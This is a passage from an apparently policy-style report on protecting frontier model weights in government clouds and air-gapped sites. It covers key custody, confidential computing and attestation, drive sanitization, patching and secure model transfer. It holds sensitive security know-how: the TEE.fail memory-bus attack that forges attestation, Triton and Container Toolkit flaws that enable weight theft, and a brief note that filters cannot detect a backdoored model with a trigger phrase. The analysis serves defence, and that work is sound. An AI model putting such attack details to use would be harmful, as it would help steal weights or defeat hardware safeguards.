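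The parties would also have to settle disputes differently. In the military, an account manager and a controlling authority answer to the same government, so a superior can decide if they disagree. A developer, a host and an agency have no common superior, and the agency might be the customer of both companies. Their contracts would have to specify the approvers and their alternates, the deadlines for answering a request, and what happens when one party refuses.

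## Who holds the encryption keys

An encrypted weight file is useless without its key, so whoever controls the key decides which machines can run the model, at least until one of them has decrypted the weights. Cloud providers offer several ways to share that control with the organizations that rent from them, and the chipmaker Nvidia now promotes one for developers whose models run on other people's machines.

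### Envelope encryption

Cloud services usually protect large files with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. Suppose a developer wants to store a one-terabyte model in a government cloud region. The developer's software requests a data key from the host's key service to encrypt the weights. AWS explains in *Generate data keys* that its service can return this key in two forms, a readable copy for immediate use and an encrypted copy that is safe to store. The software encrypts the weights with the readable copy, erases that copy, and stores the encrypted one beside the weight file.

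The service encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Outside China, AWS uses HSMs validated at Security Level 3 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the service. If the server has permission, the HSM decrypts the data key, which is only a few dozen bytes, and returns it. The server then uses the key to decrypt the terabyte of weights itself.

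A policy attached to the master key lists who may use the key and under what conditions. Controlling that policy gives as much power as holding the key, because an administrator who can add an account to the list can have the HSM decrypt the data key without seeing the master key.

Envelope encryption leaves weights exposed to any server that keeps the unencrypted data key. AWS does not store or track data keys after issuing them, so the server can decrypt the weights file again, or any copy of it, without another request. The key service can log each request for the data key, but not what the server does with the key afterward.

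### Four ways to hold the master key

In cloud documentation, the "customer" is whoever holds the account. For a government model, the account could belong to the developer, an integrator such as Palantir, or the agency, so the table uses "account holder" instead.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt the weights | Who can revoke access | What happens if the link to the key holder is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
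| Host-managed keys | The host and any account it admits | The host | Nothing, since the keys are in the host's own region |
| Account holder's keys in the host's HSM | Anyone the account holder's policy admits, including the host's services | The account holder | Loading continues under the existing policy, which the account holder can't change |
| Keys held outside the host | The host's services, each time the outside key manager agrees | The outside key holder | New loads fail; a running model continues |
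| Developer's keys, released after attestation | Approved software on approved hardware | The developer, through its release policy | New loads fail if the key manager is remote; if it is on site, they continue and the developer can't revoke |

Host-managed keys are the simplest option. The host creates the keys, and the account holder doesn't have to look after them and usually can't control how they work, according to *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), by NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency). These keys protect the weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from the host.

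An account holder that manages its own key can write the key's policy, choose how often to replace the key, and sometimes generate it elsewhere and import it. But the host still runs the equipment, and NSA and CISA warn that this limits how much assurance an account holder can expect. With a dedicated HSM, the host supplies only the device, its power, its network connection and its physical security. The account holder then has to administer the device, which is a risk if it lacks the staff.

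Integrators make the division less clear. NSA and CISA point out that when one provider sells a service on another's cloud, the two may split key management without the customer knowing how. Palantir offered Claude on AWS's cloud through this kind of partnership.

An outside party has more control when it holds a key itself. AWS's *External key stores* describes an arrangement in which AWS encrypts with its own key, then sends the result to an outside key manager for a second layer of encryption, so neither can decrypt it alone. The outside key holder can approve or refuse each request and keep its own log. A developer holding the outside key would know each time a machine asked to decrypt the weights, without seeing any prompts.

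AWS discourages most customers from keeping their keys in an outside key manager, because it thinks the added delay and risk of outages will usually outweigh the security benefit. It recommends a round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds between its region and the key manager. An air-gapped region could not reach an HSM at the developer's headquarters, so the developer would have to place its device on the classified network, in the care of people with clearances.

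### What revoking a key does

Revoking a key does not immediately cut off a running server's access to encrypted data. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a server with an encrypted virtual disk. When the server attaches the disk, the key service decrypts the data key, which then stays in the server's hardware. If the account holder disables the master key an hour later, the server can still read and write to the disk. The disk becomes inaccessible only after someone detaches it and tries to reattach it. Revocation would affect a model already loaded into accelerator memory even less, since the model may not need the disk until the next restart.

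Revocation is more useful for retiring old copies. If an outside holder permanently withdraws its key, anything still encrypted under that key becomes unrecoverable, including copies on forgotten backup disks. With such a key, Anthropic could have retired the encrypted copies of Claude Gov without relying on the defense department or its contractors to delete them.

NSA and CISA explain that a key deleted from the host's service often stays recoverable for a time, and that providers frequently guarantee its destruction only after several months. They also warn that losing a key can make encrypted forensic evidence unreadable. After a suspected leak, a developer might therefore do better to disable its key than to destroy it.

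### Loading a model with the developer's keys

In the arrangements that rely only on a key policy, an ordinary server receives a readable data key, which its administrator may be able to copy. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the software managing the server can't read it, and the accelerator isolates its own memory similarly. Attestation lets an outsider check the setup before sending a key. The hardware signs a report on its state and the software it has loaded, and a program called a verifier compares the report with a list of approved values.

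Nvidia considers theft of weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Its reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's machines is meant to address that risk. In the *Introduction* to this architecture, Nvidia promises that the developer keeps "exclusive control" of its weights without seeing the customer's inputs or outputs. If this works, advocates of developer control and advocates of customer control both get much of what they want.

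Suppose an agency keeps the servers in its own building and pays a contractor to run them. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how the model would load:

1. The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image with the software that runs the model. It encrypts the weights and places their key, with a policy for releasing it, in a key manager on the site.
2. The contractor configures the servers, switches the accelerators to confidential mode, and starts the virtual machine from the developer's image.
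3. The verifier sends the virtual machine a new random number.
4. The virtual machine collects signed evidence about the processor, the accelerators and its own software. The evidence is tied to the random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the evidence. It rejects the machine if it finds unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate.
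6. The key manager confirms the virtual machine's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over a secure channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls and what it should not have. The main entries are below, each matched to the closest equivalent party in a government deployment.

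| Nvidia's term | Closest equivalent | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer | Weights, virtual machine image, key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Customer | Approved users, rules for data and its retention | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Host | Servers, firmware, networking, incident response | Unencrypted weights, their keys or decrypted memory |
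| Confidential-computing software provider | A vendor | Attestation software and measuring tools | Model keys in live use, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | Not fixed | Approved values, verifier policy, key-release policy, key manager | Administration of the servers, by default |

Nvidia lists the key-release policy under both the model provider and the key-release authority. This probably means that the developer writes the policy and the authority enforces it. But anyone who can change the approved values can also approve a machine the developer doesn't know about. The key-release authority therefore has much of the power over the weights, and Nvidia does not assign that role to a particular party. Under Nvidia's *Reference Implementations*, each deployment names who controls what, although Nvidia recommends that the developer control the key policy and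 the customer control the infrastructure.

The example build uses a key manager from Fortanix, a security company. Fortanix's *DCAP Offline Attestation* explains that the product runs inside a protected area of an Intel processor to keep the keys from even highly privileged attackers. This should stop a server administrator from reading the keys out of memory, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest administrator who controls key release. Nvidia says its design does not cover that danger.

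The customer also takes a risk, because the developer supplies a sealed virtual machine that the agency's staff can't log in to. Nvidia acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious virtual machine image. An agency worried about a "poisoned" model would have the same worry about the software around it. Nvidia suggests that high-assurance deployments may need a source code review or an outside audit. The customer controls the network paths, so on an air-gapped network the image would have no direct way to send anything to the developer.

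The customer also depends on the developer whenever the model restarts. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the developer disables the model's key and the service must then fail at startup. This power is close to the veto that Emil Michael objected to, though the developer could give it up for machines approved in advance, as under joint custody.

Products have improved since RAND's 2024 assessment, but it is still uncertain how ready the technology is for the largest models. Nvidia claims that its third generation performs comparably to a system without encryption, but the server in its validated example has about 760 gigabytes of accelerator memory, too little for a one-terabyte model. The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, also lack some of the required host software support, though later versions include it.

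### Attestation across an air gap

The companies that made a machine's chips can check it over the internet, but an air-gapped machine can't reach their online services. Intel describes a setup with two independent verifiers: its own online service for the processor and Nvidia's for the accelerator.

The ordinary local verifier described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares evidence with approved values on site, but it still contacts Nvidia to get those values and to check whether a certificate has been revoked. For isolated sites, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores the approved values and revocation information locally. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

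The processor needs its own imported files. In the offline procedure in Intel's *Cache Management Flows*, an administrator exports identifying information from the servers to a file. Someone carries the file to an internet-connected machine, which sends the information to Intel and downloads certificates and other verification data. The downloaded data goes back across the air gap, and an administrator imports it. The outgoing file describes machines on a classified network, so the authorizing official would presumably have to approve its release.

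The site has to repeat this procedure before short-lived data expires and whenever Intel announces a relevant vulnerability. Until the new files arrive, the verifier may accept a machine that Intel already knows is vulnerable. Once they arrive, it may refuse to release a key to an unpatched machine.

AMD's processors need a similar import. In *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, describes carrying in the certificates and, separately, a list of the ones AMD has revoked. Its verifier rejects a list that AMD has not signed, that has expired, or that is older than the one it already has. A dishonest courier could therefore delay an update but not forge one.

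Attestation fails if the stored revocation list is out of date, and by default Anjuna's software treats a list as out of date after 24 hours. An operator can rely on AMD's later expiry date instead, but a late delivery could still prevent a military system from restarting. An emergency override suspends revocation checks, so the parties would have to agree on who may use it.

Someone inside the network has to run the verifier. If the host runs it, the host is checking its own machines, and its administrators could approve a machine that the developer would have refused. In a classified cloud region, the customer is a better choice because it doesn't operate the servers. In the agency's own building, the customer may operate both the servers and the verifier. In that case, the developer has good reason to want its own cleared employee or an independent assessor to run the verifier instead.

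If the agency refuses, it could at least export records of the verifier's decisions and the key manager's releases. These would show which machines had received the key and under which version of the policy, without including prompts. They would be less reliable than an independent verifier because the agency's administrators could alter them before export unless the key manager signed them.

### Options for the weights in government clouds

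Cloud providers mostly describe key management as a way for account holders to protect their own data. Whether a government cloud's key management options also cover the weights depends on who stores them. If a developer or an agency puts the weight file in its own account, it can encrypt the file like any other. If the host sells the model as a service, the agency might hold the key to its prompts and stored documents while the host encrypts the weights with a different key. An agency's claim to hold "its own keys" is therefore not enough to determine who can decrypt the model.

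AWS offers external key stores in every region that has its key service except the two in China. This includes GovCloud, its US government region for unclassified work. The AWS *GenerateDataKey* documentation also describes a form of attested release for AWS's own Nitro systems, in which the key service encrypts a data key so that only an attested environment can read it. A developer would still need assurance about the accelerators, because the weights end up there.

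Google has made the clearest public offer to protect a frontier model on a customer's premises. Google Cloud says customers can run its Gemini models on Nvidia Blackwell systems at their own sites, with or without an outside connection, through Google Distributed Cloud. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the product supports confidential computing on processors and accelerators. Nvidia says this protects the model's owner as well as the customer's prompts.

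Google both develops Gemini and supplies the platform here, so those two roles are not split between organizations. Cirrascale, a separate hosting company, also offers Gemini, including in fully air-gapped environments, so the developer, host and customer could be three different organizations. Under either offer, it remains unclear who would run the key manager and the verifier on a classified network.

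AWS and Microsoft appear to have made no comparable public commitment about the weights of models in their classified regions, so a developer would have to get such terms in a contract.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the signing keys inside the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that it requires physical access to the server. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and uses the traffic it observes to recover cryptographic keys, including those that sign attestation reports.

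Recovering an attestation signing key is worse than reading some of one machine's memory, because an attacker could use the key to make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. That machine would appear to pass every check, so the developer's key manager would send it the decryption key. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing by letting an attacker run AI workloads without the protection. The weakness therefore extends beyond the processors, although the researchers did not have to break the accelerator itself.

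The chipmakers did not promise a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what the product is supposed to withstand. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope, a position it had also taken on Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on servers with an older type of memory. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from the scope of its reference architecture.

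These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, and confidential computing still has some value despite the research. A remote intruder, or an administrator working from a desk, can't put a device inside a server. In a guarded facility, an insider would have to open the machine without anyone noticing, which is riskier than copying a file. But the people with physical access work for the host or the customer, the organizations the developer hoped it wouldn't have to trust.

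Outsiders also have trouble checking for other weaknesses. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of Nvidia's Hopper chips, reports that the design is hard to analyze because the software is proprietary and public specifications are lacking. A developer that relies on this design to protect weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars therefore has to trust much of what Nvidia says about its security.

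### Once the weights are in memory

Suppose a developer learns that a technician who services the classified servers works for a foreign intelligence agency. If the developer can withdraw the key, no new machine can load the model, and encrypted copies on backup disks stay unreadable unless the technician also has the data key. Servers already running the model will keep running it until the host or the customer shuts them down, and any decrypted copy the technician has made will still work.

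Controlling the encryption keys is a good way to protect weights in storage and in transit, and to limit which machines may load them. It can also produce a record of each load, which could expose an unauthorized attempt. After decryption, the weights' security depends on the hardware that protects the memory and the software running inside it. A flaw in the program that runs the model could leak the weights even from an approved machine with valid attestation.

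For a classified cloud region, the evidence favors giving the weights their own key and having the developer write the policy for releasing it. Because the host runs the servers, the customer should run the key manager and the verifier. The developer should agree in advance to restarts on approved machines. This arrangement would keep the key from the host's ordinary administrators without letting the developer interrupt an operation, but it would protect much less against a technician who can open the servers.

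## Who has physical custody of the hardware

Whoever holds the encryption keys can limit which machines load a model, but someone else may own, repair and scrap those machines. A thief could recover weights from any drive that has held them, and on a classified network the developer normally can't take such a drive back. Physical custody therefore belongs to the host or the customer, and the developer has to rely on evidence of how that party handled the hardware.

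### Where the copies are

A developer delivers one set of weights, but copies soon exist in many places. On an air-gapped network, the weights arrive on a transport drive. Staff load them onto a staging server to check for malware and confirm the developer's signature, then move them to a storage array, a bank of drives that serves the whole cluster. Each server may keep another copy on its own flash drives so it can restart quickly. To run the model, the server loads the weights through its main memory into the accelerators.

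Suppose a cluster has 20 servers, each with a cached copy of the weights on disk and another full copy in memory to run the model. With one copy each on the transport drive, the staging server, the array and a backup system, the site has 44 copies. If the power failed, the 20 copies in memory would be lost and the other 24 would survive.

The table shows a typical arrangement. "Site operator" means the host in a cloud region and usually the customer in its own building.

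| Location | Who holds it | Likely state of the weights | What remains without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport drive | Developer or courier, then the site's security staff | Encrypted | Everything |
| Staging server | Site operator | Encrypted, unless staff decrypt them for testing | Everything on its drives |
| Storage array | Site operator | Encrypted and spread over many drives | Everything |
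| Local flash cache | Site operator | Encrypted or not, depending on the setup | Everything |
| Main memory | Site operator | Readable on an ordinary server; protected under confidential computing | Nothing after about an hour |
| Accelerator memory | Site operator | Decrypted | Nothing after about an hour |
| Backups | Site operator, perhaps in a second building | Usually encrypted | Everything |
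| Failed parts | Site operator, though the manufacturer may want them back | Same as before the failure | Everything on drives |
| Retired equipment | Site operator until disposal | Same as when last used | Everything on drives that nobody has erased |

A thief might need several drives from the array to get the whole model, since each might hold only a small part, but a single drive from a server's cache could hold all of it. A copy of the model in main memory can also end up on disk, because an operating system may save the contents of memory there after a crash so that engineers can find the cause.

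The transport drive is the first hardware the developer gives up. In its policy for its own systems, NSA (2019) allowed a magnetic or solid-state device to be used for only one data transfer, because the approved ways of sanitizing such a device destroy it. Under a similar rule, each new version of a model would use up a drive.

### Clear, purge and destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) revises SP 800-88, NIST's guide to removing data from storage. The July draft describes three methods, which differ in how hard it is to recover the data and whether the drive can be reused. NIST published the final version, Revision 2, in September 2025.

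To clear a drive, software overwrites every location that the user can reach. This protects the data from someone with ordinary recovery tools, but flash drives keep spare capacity that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, of which the user can reach 900. Old data could survive in the other 124 gigabytes, which is enough space for about an eighth of a one-terabyte model.

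Purging a drive makes its data infeasible to recover, even for an advanced laboratory, and usually leaves the drive usable. Many drives have a dedicated erase command that reaches the hidden areas, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. Degaussing, which uses a strong magnetic field, works on some magnetic disks but not on flash.

Destruction also makes recovery infeasible, and it leaves the drive unusable. Staff can burn the drive, melt it or break it into tiny particles. Bending it or shooting a hole through it may leave readable pieces. Chandramouli and Hibbard would limit even shredding to the least sensitive data, because a small fragment of modern storage can hold so much.

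Cryptographic erasure purges data by destroying the encryption key and leaving the encrypted data in place. It takes a fraction of a second, regardless of the drive's size. An organization that rents cloud storage may have no other way to purge its data, since it has no access to the physical drives. But it works only if the data was encrypted when it reached the drive and no copy of the key survives in a backup or elsewhere. The second condition is hard to meet for a model in service, because the key manager, the developer and the running servers may all have copies of the key.

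Commercial practice is moving away from destroying drives, which *Storage Security Shake Up*, from the storage industry association SNIA, describes as "becoming less acceptable" to many organizations. A host's usual procedure may therefore be to purge and reuse a drive, but that would not be enough for a drive leaving a classified region.

### Stricter rules for classified media

NIST's guide does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it. Under NIST's media sanitization control, MP-6, NSA standards apply to classified media, according to the text on STIG Viewer.

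A defense department inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), does not allow staff to declassify a drive by overwriting it. They must sanitize or destroy a classified drive under NSA guidance before releasing it to a vendor or throwing it away.

NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) gives two methods for destroying flash drives, which are grinding them up in an approved machine or burning them at more than 500°C. The 2014 edition specified particles about two millimeters across, while the new one refers readers to a list of evaluated machines. Staff can also degauss magnetic disks, but must then bend the platters inside. The manual does not list cryptographic erasure as a method, though NSA's equipment lists may contain other methods. After destruction, an official decides whether the remains are unclassified and fit for disposal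 or recycling. The manual binds only NSA and its contractors, but the defense checklist directs other parts of the department to the same guidance.

These rules mostly help the developer, because nobody can recover a model from two-millimeter particles. But the developer and the government conflict over evidence. After a suspected leak, the developer might want to examine a drive for signs that someone had copied the weights. The drive may also hold classified prompts, so it can't go to the developer's laboratory. A cleared employee might be able to inspect it on site if the agency agrees, but only before it is destroyed.

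The rules are much looser while a drive stays on the classified network. Under the defense checklist, staff may reuse an overwritten drive at its original classification level. When an agency stops using a model, the host could overwrite the weights and assign the drive to another Secret project. Part of the model could remain in the drive's spare capacity for years, within reach of cleared people with no reason to handle it. If the host had encrypted the weights, those people would also need the key. A developer that wants its weights purged when a contract ends should therefore ask for that explicitly.

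### What remains in an accelerator

Data-center accelerators usually keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of dynamic memory (DRAM) that gradually loses its contents without power. NSA treats DRAM as sanitized within 60 minutes after staff remove all power, including backup batteries. It also advises holding down the power button on unplugged equipment to drain the capacitors. A site could require that every accelerator go without power for an hour before staff remove it from its server.

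The rest of the board needs separate treatment because it also carries chips that keep their contents without power, such as the flash memory that stores startup software. To find them, the owner can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the types of memory in a product and shows which ones keep their contents without power.

Nvidia provides such a statement for Jetson Thor, a small module for robots and other devices. It lists 128 gigabytes of main memory that clears when the power goes off, and 512 megabits of flash that holds startup software. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* covers server parts. For each memory chip, Supermicro states whether it holds user data and how to erase it. Nvidia does not appear to have published an equivalent statement for the data-center accelerators that run frontier models, though it may supply one to customers who ask.

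The Jetson module's 512 megabits of flash equal 64 megabytes, or about one part in 16,000 of a one-terabyte model, so very little of a model could remain on an accelerator board with a similar amount. A decryption key is a bigger worry, because it would easily fit. A statement of volatility would not rule out a stored key, because it covers what the manufacturer designed each chip to store, and an intruder who altered the startup software might store something else there. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise comparing these statements cautiously, because manufacturers describe volatility differently.

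A site would have to deal with this flash before returning a failed accelerator. For printers and some hybrid drives, NSA allows staff to separate the parts that keep data and sanitize them separately. NSA's manual gives no procedure for accelerators, but the agency has a research center that takes questions about equipment the manual doesn't cover. The customer would do better to ask before buying, while it can still choose other hardware.

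### Substitutes for getting the drive back

A destruction certificate is the easiest form of evidence to provide. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording the drive's make, model and serial number, the sanitization method, the tool, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. Their list has no field for the files on the drive, so the developer would have to ask the host to add the model version.

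Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that certificates are much less useful if the organization hasn't tracked its drives from the start. A host that lost one of its 60 drives could produce 59 accurate certificates, and the developer would have no way to notice the missing one. The developer therefore needs an inventory, similar to the signed custody records used for cryptographic keys, to compare with the certificates.

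Witnessed destruction is harder to fake. A cleared employee of the developer could match a drive's serial number to the inventory and watch the drive go into the machine. The employee has to do this during the destruction, because NSA wants staff to destroy media in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, so individual drives can't be identified later. Sending a witness for every failed drive would be expensive in a large cluster. Sending one makes more sense when a site retires all its copies of a model.

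Neither a destruction certificate nor a witness to the destruction can show that nobody copied the drive beforehand. The certificate would look the same if a technician had first taken the drive home for a weekend. The time between removal and destruction is therefore worth recording, as is the drive's location throughout.

A developer that controls the master key can make the weights on a drive unreadable by destroying the key, without entering the building. This works even if the host has lost the drive or the drive no longer responds to commands, because the master key is stored elsewhere, provided no server has kept the data key. But if the same data key protects the copies still in service, they become unreadable too. To avoid this, the site would first have to encrypt the live copies with a new key and delete any remaining copies of the old one.

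Since the manual doesn't list this method for classified media, the host would still have to destroy the drive. The developer is best protected by destroying the key first and then checking a certificate against the inventory, with a witness for large retirements. None of these measures protects a cached copy that the server stored unencrypted, so the host should encrypt the caches too.

### A failed drive under warranty

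Suppose a cloud provider runs a model on Nvidia servers in its IL6 region, and a solid-state drive in one server fails. The drive holds a complete cached copy of the weights and perhaps some Secret prompts. The manufacturer offers a replacement but wants the failed drive back.

The host can't release a failed drive. The drive may not accept an erase command, and even a successful overwrite would not make it releasable. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider a drive exchanged under warranty to be outside the organization's control if it won't be returned. They consider a drive under repair to be still within the organization's control if a contract protects the information or if the organization supervises the work on its own site, so a manufacturer's engineer could still visit under escort.

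The defense checklist assigns the disposal procedure to the security manager, in coordination with the local authorizing official or IT staff. According to the checklist, the method can vary with the owner of the drive. Several agencies may also share the region, and each could have its own authorizing official. The provider and its government customers should therefore agree on a procedure before any hardware fails.

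Manufacturers already sell a solution to the warranty problem. For some of its systems, Nvidia offers media retention, which lets customers keep eligible parts that may contain sensitive data (*Value Add Support Services*). One version covers solid-state drives and another covers a wider range of parts. The drive version required an active support contract in 2023 (Nvidia, *Media Retention Services*). Without this service, a host that couldn't return an old drive would probably have to pay for the replacement.

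The host's cleared staff then remove the drive, record its serial number and lock it away until they can put it through an approved machine. Whoever checks the result signs the certificate. For systems on NIST's high baseline, the organization must also review, approve, track, document and verify the disposal. A government official, or someone the government has authorized, decides whether the remains are unclassified. If the servers were in the agency's own building, the agency's staff would probably do all of this themselves.

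Neither the defense checklist nor NSA's manual requires anyone to inform a company whose software was on the drive, so by default the developer learns nothing. A contract could require the host to report that a drive holding weights had failed, whether the weights were encrypted, when staff removed and destroyed the drive, and who signed. The host could replace the serial number with a code if the agency worried about revealing details of its hardware. The developer could use the report to update its inventory and ask about any drive that staff took too long to destroy.

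## Who patches the software and replaces the model

Even with careful disposal of old drives, a software flaw can let an intruder copy the weights while the model is running. Researchers regularly find such flaws, and on an air-gapped network someone has to bring in each patch through a controlled transfer. New versions of the model come in the same way, but they add another risk because whoever trains them can change what the model does.

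### Four things to update

The model's weights need updates, and so do the firmware, drivers, inference server and safety stack. Firmware is the built-in software that starts each chip, and drivers let the operating system use the accelerators. The inference server loads the weights, passes prompts to the model and returns its answers. The safety stack checks the prompts and answers.

The table shows a likely division of the work in a classified cloud region. If the model runs in the agency's own building, the agency may do the host's share.

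| Update | Who produces it | Who tests it | Who approves it | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and drivers | Makers of the chips and servers | Host | Host | Host |
| Inference server | Chipmaker, open-source project, host or developer | Host | Host, with the customer for major changes | Host |
| Safety stack | Developer | Developer, then host and customer | Disputed between developer and customer | Host |
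| Weights | Developer | Developer, then host and customer | Customer | Host |

In Nvidia's confidential computing design, the inference server runs inside the developer's sealed virtual machine, so the host can't patch it and has to wait for the developer to build a new image.

Patches also affect attestation. A patched machine reports different software, and the verifier will refuse it unless someone has already added the new version to the list of approved values. If the host installs the patch before the list is updated, the model may not restart. Once every machine has the patch, someone should also remove the old version from the list, or a machine running the flawed version could still get the key.

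A new model may need a newer inference server, which may need a newer driver, so a site that puts off patches may be unable to load the next model. Even a routine patch can slightly change the model's answers, because the accelerators may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The customer should therefore rerun some of its model tests after a patch to the inference server.

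### Crossing the air gap

Suppose a developer has a new one-terabyte model for an agency's Secret network. The details vary between sites, but the transfer might go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, lists the files with a hash of each (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents), and signs the list.
2. The host's staff receive the package on an unclassified network, check the signature and scan the files for malware.
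3. They carry the package across on a drive, or send it through a one-way link or a cross-domain solution, a controlled system for moving data between networks of different classification.
4. Staff on the classified side check the signature again and load the model in a test enclave, a group of machines that no operational user depends on.
5. The host and the agency run test prompts and compare the answers with the current model's.
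6. The agency approves the change.
7. The host installs the model on a few servers, watches for faults, and then updates the rest. It keeps the old version so that it can roll back.

A one-way link is a device that physically limits data to one direction. Nothing can leak out through it, but the receiving machine can't request a damaged piece again, so the sender has to include extra data for repairing errors. If the installation fails, the developer will hear about it only if someone writes a report and gets approval to send it out.

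The developer and the host can use only approved cross-domain products. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), NSA's director sets requirements for these products through the Committee on National Security Systems and tests the products before approval. The memorandum has no specific rules for model files.

Transferring a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If a content filter could inspect only ten megabytes per second, the same file would take about 28 hours, which is inconvenient but still much shorter than a month of testing.

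### What the checks can show

Content filters work best on files with a predictable structure. A filter can take a document apart, remove any embedded programs, check the rest against the rules for that format, and build a clean copy. Filters are much less effective on weights, because almost any sequence of numbers is a valid set of weights. A filter can check that the file has the expected size and layout, and it can accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers, since some older model formats can run code when opened. But it cannot detect from the numbers whether the developer trained the model to behave badly after a rare phrase.

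Rebuilding the file doesn't help much either. If the filter changes the weights, it may damage the model, and the developer's signature will no longer match the file.

Encryption makes inspection harder still, because properly encrypted weights look random. To inspect them, staff would have to decrypt them, probably on a staging server with weaker protection than the machines that will run the model. A reasonable compromise would be to let the encrypted file through if its signature is valid and inspect the weights only inside a protected test enclave. The agency would have to accept that its usual filters hadn't checked the contents.

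A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one originally hashed. A valid signature also shows that someone with the developer's signing key approved that exact file. Both checks can pass even if an intruder at the developer tampered with the model before it was signed, or if someone copied the package in transit.

An old package with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so someone could deliver it in place of the current one. The receiving system should therefore also check version numbers and normally reject any version older than the one installed. The host may need to reinstall an earlier version in an emergency, so the parties should agree in advance which versions are allowed and who can authorize this.

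### Flaws that could have exposed a model

A container keeps one program separate from the others on the same machine, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets containers use Nvidia's accelerators. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in the toolkit that lets a program escape its container and take control of the whole machine (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10). They demonstrated it at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

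The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw reported to Nvidia on June 5, 2025. Nvidia had issued a fix by the time the public advisory came out on July 21. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. A customer on a shared server could meet that condition and then reach another customer's model, whereas someone attacking a server reserved for one model would first need to find a way to run code on it.

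Wiz also found three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's inference server, and reported them in May 2025. An attacker could combine them to take complete control of a server by sending it requests. The researchers warned that this could lead to "the theft of valuable AI models", according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. Red Hot Cyber rates the severity of two of them at 8.1 and 7.5. The more severe one became public on August 6 and affects every version before 25.07, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025).

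An air gap would stop a stranger on the internet from sending those requests, but not someone inside the network who could reach the server. The researchers showed what was possible but reported no actual theft. Hosts of frontier models may use other inference software, though it could have similar flaws.

### Patch deadlines

NIST's flaw-repair control, SI-2, requires patching. In June, CISA's binding directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) made the patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies much stricter. Agencies must check whether the flawed machine is reachable from the public internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and whether a successful attack would give them total or only partial control.

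If a flaw is serious on all four counts, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check for a break-in, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), which calls the schedule "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Other flaws have deadlines of up to 60 days or can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must follow these deadlines from December 7, 2026.

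Commercial cloud hosts face the same date. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027 but brought them forward by about six months. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. A provider may reduce the danger from a flaw instead of fully repairing it, for example by making the machine unreachable from the internet.

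These priorities suit an agency worried mainly about outside attacks, but they suit model weights on an isolated network less well. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes CISA's July 2025 rating of the container flaw, which lists no known exploitation, an attack that can't be automated, and total control for a successful attacker. A machine on an air-gapped network wouldn't be publicly exposed either, so the flaw would meet only one of the four conditions and the three-day deadline wouldn't apply. Yet the flaw could give an insider, the most likely thief on such a network, control of the server that holds the weights.

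CISA's directive doesn't apply to national security systems. On those systems, the White House lets the Committee on National Security Systems order an agency to deal with a vulnerability. If the threat is serious enough, the NSA director can issue an emergency directive, which also covers systems that a contractor operates for an agency. The government can therefore make a host act, but NSPM-12 sets no standard deadline, so a developer that wants one on a classified network has to ask for it in the contract.

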